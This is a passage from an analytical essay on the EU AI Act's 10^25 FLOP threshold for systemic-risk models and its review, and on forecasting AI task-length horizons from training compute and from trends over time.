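Defenders of the threshold can reply that it only decides which models the Commission looks at first. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that the Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The criteria, listed in Annex XIII of the Act (as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the data set, the types of input and output, and compute, for which cost, training time or energy use can substitute.

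A provider above the threshold can challenge the presumption by trying to show that its model lacks high-impact capabilities. The European Commission accepts forecast benchmark results as evidence, including forecasts "based on scaling analyses", so scaling laws may also support an exemption under the Act. The provider bears the burden of proof, and a promise to make the model safer does not count.

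Exemption is a more reliable correction than designation. A company whose model's risk is overstated has good reason to ask for an exemption, but a company below the threshold has no duty to notify the Commission and little reason to draw attention to its model. Designation therefore depends on officials or the scientific panel discovering the risk, which is easy for a famous model like R1 but harder for one that few people have tested.

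Caputo's more dramatic scenario, with many small companies at the frontier, was conditional, and he thought a return to scale was quite possible. He noted that inference and synthetic data could also favour companies with a lot of compute. OpenAI's flagship of September 2026 came from its largest training run, which suggests that a high compute count still identifies some of the most important models. Compute is less reliable for deciding which models below the threshold are safe to ignore.

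### The threshold under review

The Act's drafters expected to revise the number. In Recital 111, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, they call it an "initial threshold" and say it should be adjusted over time and supplemented with benchmarks. In July 2025, the regulatory news service MLex reported that the Commission would brief member states that September on plans for an update (Bertuzzi, 2025). France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision.

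*EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) summarises an internal note, seen by MLex, that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. The note gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, which a test based less on compute would need. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that by April the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the coming months.

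The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, did not change the presumption at 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's consolidated text marks every passage the package changed, and the presumption is not marked.

The threshold's two aims require opposite changes. The number should rise as training runs grow if the aim is to catch the most advanced models of the day, but it should fall if the aim is to catch every model above a fixed level of danger, because better methods let developers reach that level with less compute. If efficiency doubled every year, a level that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 would take about 1.3 × 10²⁴ in 2026. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities supports raising the number, while the examples it gives of reasons for an update, such as algorithmic improvements, could support lowering it.

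Neither change would fix the relative weight given to different kinds of compute. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would exempt many smaller companies, but it would still count a FLOP of RL the same as a FLOP of pretraining.

The Commission can at least obtain figures that outsiders lack. It has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. On 29 August, its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set concerned safety, security and external evaluation, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. Unlike forecasters, the Office can demand documentation and, if the answers are insufficient, evaluate a model itself.

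### Predicting task length from FLOP

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. It records how long each task takes a skilled person, then finds the length at which the model succeeds half of the time, called the model's time horizon. A model with a one-hour time horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a person an hour.

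Pairing METR's horizons with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute gives a simple forecasting equation:

H = kC^0.694

H is the time horizon, C is the training compute and k is a fitted constant. Ten times more compute goes with a horizon about five times longer. A fit to only GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gives a neater line with an exponent of 0.509, so the same increase in compute goes with a horizon 3.2 times longer.

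The equation compares models of different dates, designs and training methods, so its exponent includes the effect of everything that improved as training runs grew. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, for example, had about as much training compute as GPT-3.5 but a much longer horizon. The equation looks like a scaling law, but Kaplan and colleagues derived theirs by varying one quantity at a time within a single recipe.

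Small differences in the exponent lead to very different forecasts. Extending the horizon from one hour to a working month, about 167 hours, would take 1,600 times more compute with the first exponent and 23,000 times more with the second. If the first line is extended further, tasks that take a person 100 years would need around 10³⁵ FLOP. Anyone who trusted the line would conclude that systems capable of such tasks are out of reach without a breakthrough in hardware or software.

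GPT-5 shows how badly the relation can fail once reasoning models enter the picture. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. With GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Epoch AI's median estimate of 5 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, the equation predicts:

3.5 × 2.5^0.694 ≈ 6.6 minutes

The measured value is more than 30 times higher than the equation predicts. METR later corrected its method, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent, but that change is too small to explain the gap. Uncertainty in the compute estimate does not explain it either. If GPT-5 had used ten times as much compute as Epoch AI estimates, the equation would still predict only 33 minutes. For the equation to predict 214 minutes, GPT-5 would have needed about 7.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than OpenAI's chips could have supplied in 2025.

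Epoch AI has no accurate compute figures for recent closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so forecasters cannot correct the equation by refitting it to those models. They can instead use GPT-2 to GPT-4, which predate reasoning models, or open-weight models with known compute, which may behave differently from the leading closed ones.

### Trends over time and what drives them

Release dates are public even when training compute is secret, so forecasters can plot ability against time instead. The length of tasks that models can complete also correlates better with release date than with training compute, partly because the usual comparison includes only models that were leading when they came out. Among models of many sizes trained with the same recipe, task length would probably correlate much more strongly with compute.

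The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the arrival of advanced AI, relies on a trend of this kind. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (April 2026), in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, put the doubling time of METR's horizon at 4 to 4.5 months. METR's own figures from January depend heavily on the period covered:

| Basis | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| METR, full series since 2019 | about 196 days | 3.6 times |
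| AI Futures Project | 4 to 4.5 months | 6 to 8 times |
| METR, since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

A trend over time can be fitted without the missing FLOP figures, but the choice of starting date changes the forecast for a single year by a factor of almost five. A series that starts in 2019 mixes years when developers mainly scaled pretraining with years when they rapidly expanded RL. Starting in 2024 avoids most of this problem, but RL was then growing from a very low level and might not sustain that pace.

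Forecasters can also extrapolate revenue without knowing anything about training. Revenue is harder to inflate than a benchmark score, since customers pay for work they find useful. But revenue equals price times usage, so it can rise even if the model hasn't improved. For example, it doubles if a company halves its price and usage quadruples. It also depends on sales staff, competition and the number of chips available to serve customers.

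Neither kind of trend can separate compute from its alternatives as a cause. Suppose that the time horizon depends on both compute and everything else that improves with time:

log₁₀ H = a + b log₁₀ C + ct

where t is time in years, b the effect of compute and c the effect of everything else, including better algorithms, better training problems and longer reasoning. If compute grows fourfold each year, log₁₀ C rises by 0.60 a year, and the horizon's logarithm rises by 0.60b + c. The trend reveals only that sum. With a doubling time of 4.5 months, the sum is 0.80, and many pairs of b and c fit equally well:

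| Effect of compute, b | Annual growth due to compute | Annual growth due to everything else | Growth if compute stopped rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 2.6 times | 2.4 times | 2.4 times |
| 0.30 | 1.5 times | 4.2 times | 4.2 times |
| 0 | none | 6.3 times | 6.3 times |

All three rows describe the same past, and the same future as long as compute keeps growing at the same rate. They diverge if something interrupts that growth, such as a chip shortage or a legal limit on large training runs. Estimating how much such a limit would slow progress requires b, which cannot be estimated from the trend over time.

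Separating the two effects requires models that don't follow the usual relation between date and compute. Qwen2-72B and GPT-3.5 were trained with similar compute at different dates, and their different horizons show that c is above zero. A good estimate of b would need models of the same date and recipe trained with very different amounts of compute. Developers train such models for their scaling ladders but rarely publish the models' performance on long tasks.
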